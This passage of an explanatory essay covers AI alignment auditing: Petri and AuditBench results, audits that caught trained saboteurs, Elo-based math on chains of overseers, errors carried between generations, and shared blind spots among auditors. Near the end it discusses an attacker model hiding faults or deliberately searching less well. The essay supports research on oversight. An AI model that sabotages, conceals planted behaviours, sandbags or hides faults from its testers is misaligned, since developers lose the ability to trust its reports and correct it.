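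Petri did slightly worse than ordinary chat overall but helped uncover different behaviors. With Petri, the agent identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it. The agent identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute what Petri missed to its default seeds, which mostly describe opportunities for high-stakes sabotage.

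The 58% average combines very different success rates across targets. The best tool succeeded in 87% of audits of document-trained models with the milder training against confession and 83% of those with the harsher kind. If the four groups count equally, the average for models trained on demonstrations is only about 31%. Nobody knows which group an accidental fault would resemble. Haiku 4.5 is newer than its target and probably more capable, so these misses can't be explained by a weak auditor facing a stronger system. The test is also lenient, since a developer who received ten suspicions about a real model would have to investigate all of them.

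*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own procedure, in which a person works with an auditing agent. The procedure identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The sample is very small, so the result is compatible with a fairly poor detection rate. A procedure that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time (0.37³). The saboteurs also had no training in concealment.

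Jordan Taylor of UK AISI, giving a personal view in 2026, thinks testers can usually find hidden goals that researchers have planted if the model is aware of having them. But Taylor suspects that overseeing today's models may be "easy-mode" compared with overseeing more capable ones.

### A chain of overseers

A fixed auditor will tend to fall behind, since attackers succeed less often as their targets outgrow them. One proposed remedy is a chain in which each model tests a slightly stronger successor. OpenAI already does something similar for misuse. As Wallace and colleagues report, it has used progressively stronger attackers to train each production model since GPT-5.2. Extending the idea to alignment requires four claims to be true:

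1. People can establish that some existing model is trustworthy enough to test others.
2. That model can find the serious faults in one that is only slightly more capable.
3. The developer can repair those faults.
4. The repaired model is then trustworthy enough to test the next one.

The experiment with saboteurs supports the claim about a trustworthy starting point, as long as the model isn't hiding anything. The claim about repair is less secure than it sounds. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated red teamer to extract confessions from their models, then trained the models not to confess. The models confessed much less often but kept the planted behaviours. The researchers did this deliberately, but a developer who trained a model on an auditor's findings could do the same by accident, removing the visible sign of a fault but not the fault itself.

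Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on the claim about slightly stronger models. They treat each test as a game between an overseer and a model trying to get past it, and measure skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

where *G* is the overseer's rating in that game and *H* is its opponent's. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it 9%. General ability has a separate rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models by people's preferences between their answers. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once further ability no longer helps.

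Every test in a chain has to succeed, so the probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the probabilities for each test. In an invented example that shows why the number of steps matters, the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both the overseer and its opponent, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent.

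| Steps in the chain | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four small steps work much better than one large one, but eight steps create too many chances to fail. A chain helps only if catching a model is easier than getting past an equally capable tester. Without that advantage for the overseer, a single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, and splitting the gap into two steps lowers the chance to 6%.

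Engels and colleagues tested how ability affects oversight by having language models play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a malicious flaw in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping. Ability helped judges in Debate but made little difference to the debaters. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the saboteurs more than the inspectors, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, though these were no harder to spot.

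With the best number of steps for each game, the predicted chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points more capable is 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These chances fall further for stronger models. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time.

These numbers are not forecasts for a real laboratory. The models acted deceptively only because they were prompted to, and an overseer got one chance per game, whereas a developer can audit a model thousands of times before relying on it. The more robust general lesson is that each test in a chain must be very reliable. If each new generation had a 10% chance of slipping past its testers with a serious fault, the chance that seven in a row avoided this would be 48%.

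### Errors carried forward

Engels and colleagues multiply the probabilities as if the tests were independent, but acknowledge that real tests may not be. A faulty model that passes its test becomes the next tester, which can make later errors more likely. How much this matters depends on whether later tests can correct earlier mistakes.

Suppose that 20% of new models have a serious fault before testing, that a sound tester catches and repairs 90% of these faults, and that a faulty tester catches and repairs only 30%. A sound tester then leaves 2% of new models faulty, and a faulty tester leaves 14%. If each model tests the next, the share of faulty models settles at about 2.3% over many generations, only slightly above the 2% expected if every tester were sound, because most faulty testers are followed by a sound model.

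The risk instead accumulates if a faulty tester always passes its fault on and never reports it. Each generation then adds another 2% risk, and after ten generations the chance of a fault is 18%. This could happen if the older model also helps to build its successor, for example by writing or selecting its training data. Treutlein and colleagues note that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help develop future ones. Developers can reduce the risk by testing each new model against all earlier findings and by using testers that had no part in building it.

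### Shared blind spots

Mixing model families is the obvious way to get an independent tester. Petri's use of auditors and judges from several companies is a step in this direction. Two auditors that each miss 20% of faults will together miss only 4% if their misses are unrelated, but still 20% if they miss the same faults.

Real auditors probably fall somewhere between these cases. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, and *Artificial Hivemind* found that models from different companies gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, but that study did not test auditing. AuditBench would be well suited to measuring the overlap in what auditors miss. Researchers could give the same planted faults to auditors from different model families and count the faults they all miss. AuditBench's main comparison varies the tools but keeps the same auditor model.

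That measurement would also miss some faults, because people can only plant faults they have thought of. Human review helps for a different reason than a second model does, since people have used attack strategies that were absent from a sample of Anvil's. Reviewers can also notice when a score is misleading, as Anthropic's researchers did with Petri's hidden opportunities. They can't read every transcript, so it makes sense for them to read some at random as well as the ones an automated judge has flagged. If they read only the flagged ones, they would miss any problem the judge missed.

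### Trusting the attacker

A capable attacker might also find a fault and not report it, or deliberately search less well than it could, and its transcripts might not reveal either. The studies discussed here contain no evidence of this, but a chain of testers eventually depends on some that are too capable for people to check by watching them work.

An untrusted attacker is a danger mostly when it reports finding nothing. People can check a reported failure by replaying the attack, even if they don't trust the attacker, but when it reports no failures they have to rely on it having searched hard enough. A developer can therefore use an untrusted attacker to find flaws, but should be reluctant to treat a report of no failures as evidence of safety.

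A developer can partly check an attacker's effort by planting models with known faults among the real targets, without identifying them, and measuring how many of the faults the attacker reports. This works only if the attacker can't tell planted faults from real ones. Otherwise it could report all the planted faults and stay silent about a real one, so test awareness can be a problem with the attacker as well as the targets. Adding a second attacker from another model family makes it harder to hide a real fault, unless both attackers have the same reason to hide it.

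The alternative is to rely on an older, less capable model that people trust more, and make up for its weakness with more computing power and access. Anthropic's government testers found more with deeper access, and helper models that wrote varied prompts raised the AuditBench agent's success rate by 16 to 23 percentage points. But access to a target's internals helped that agent much less. Five tools that read or changed internal activity raised its average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes underused a tool, failed to separate useful signals from noise, or saw the evidence without working out what it meant. A developer who gives a weaker tester more access should therefore plant faults in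 a model and check that the tester can use the access to find them.
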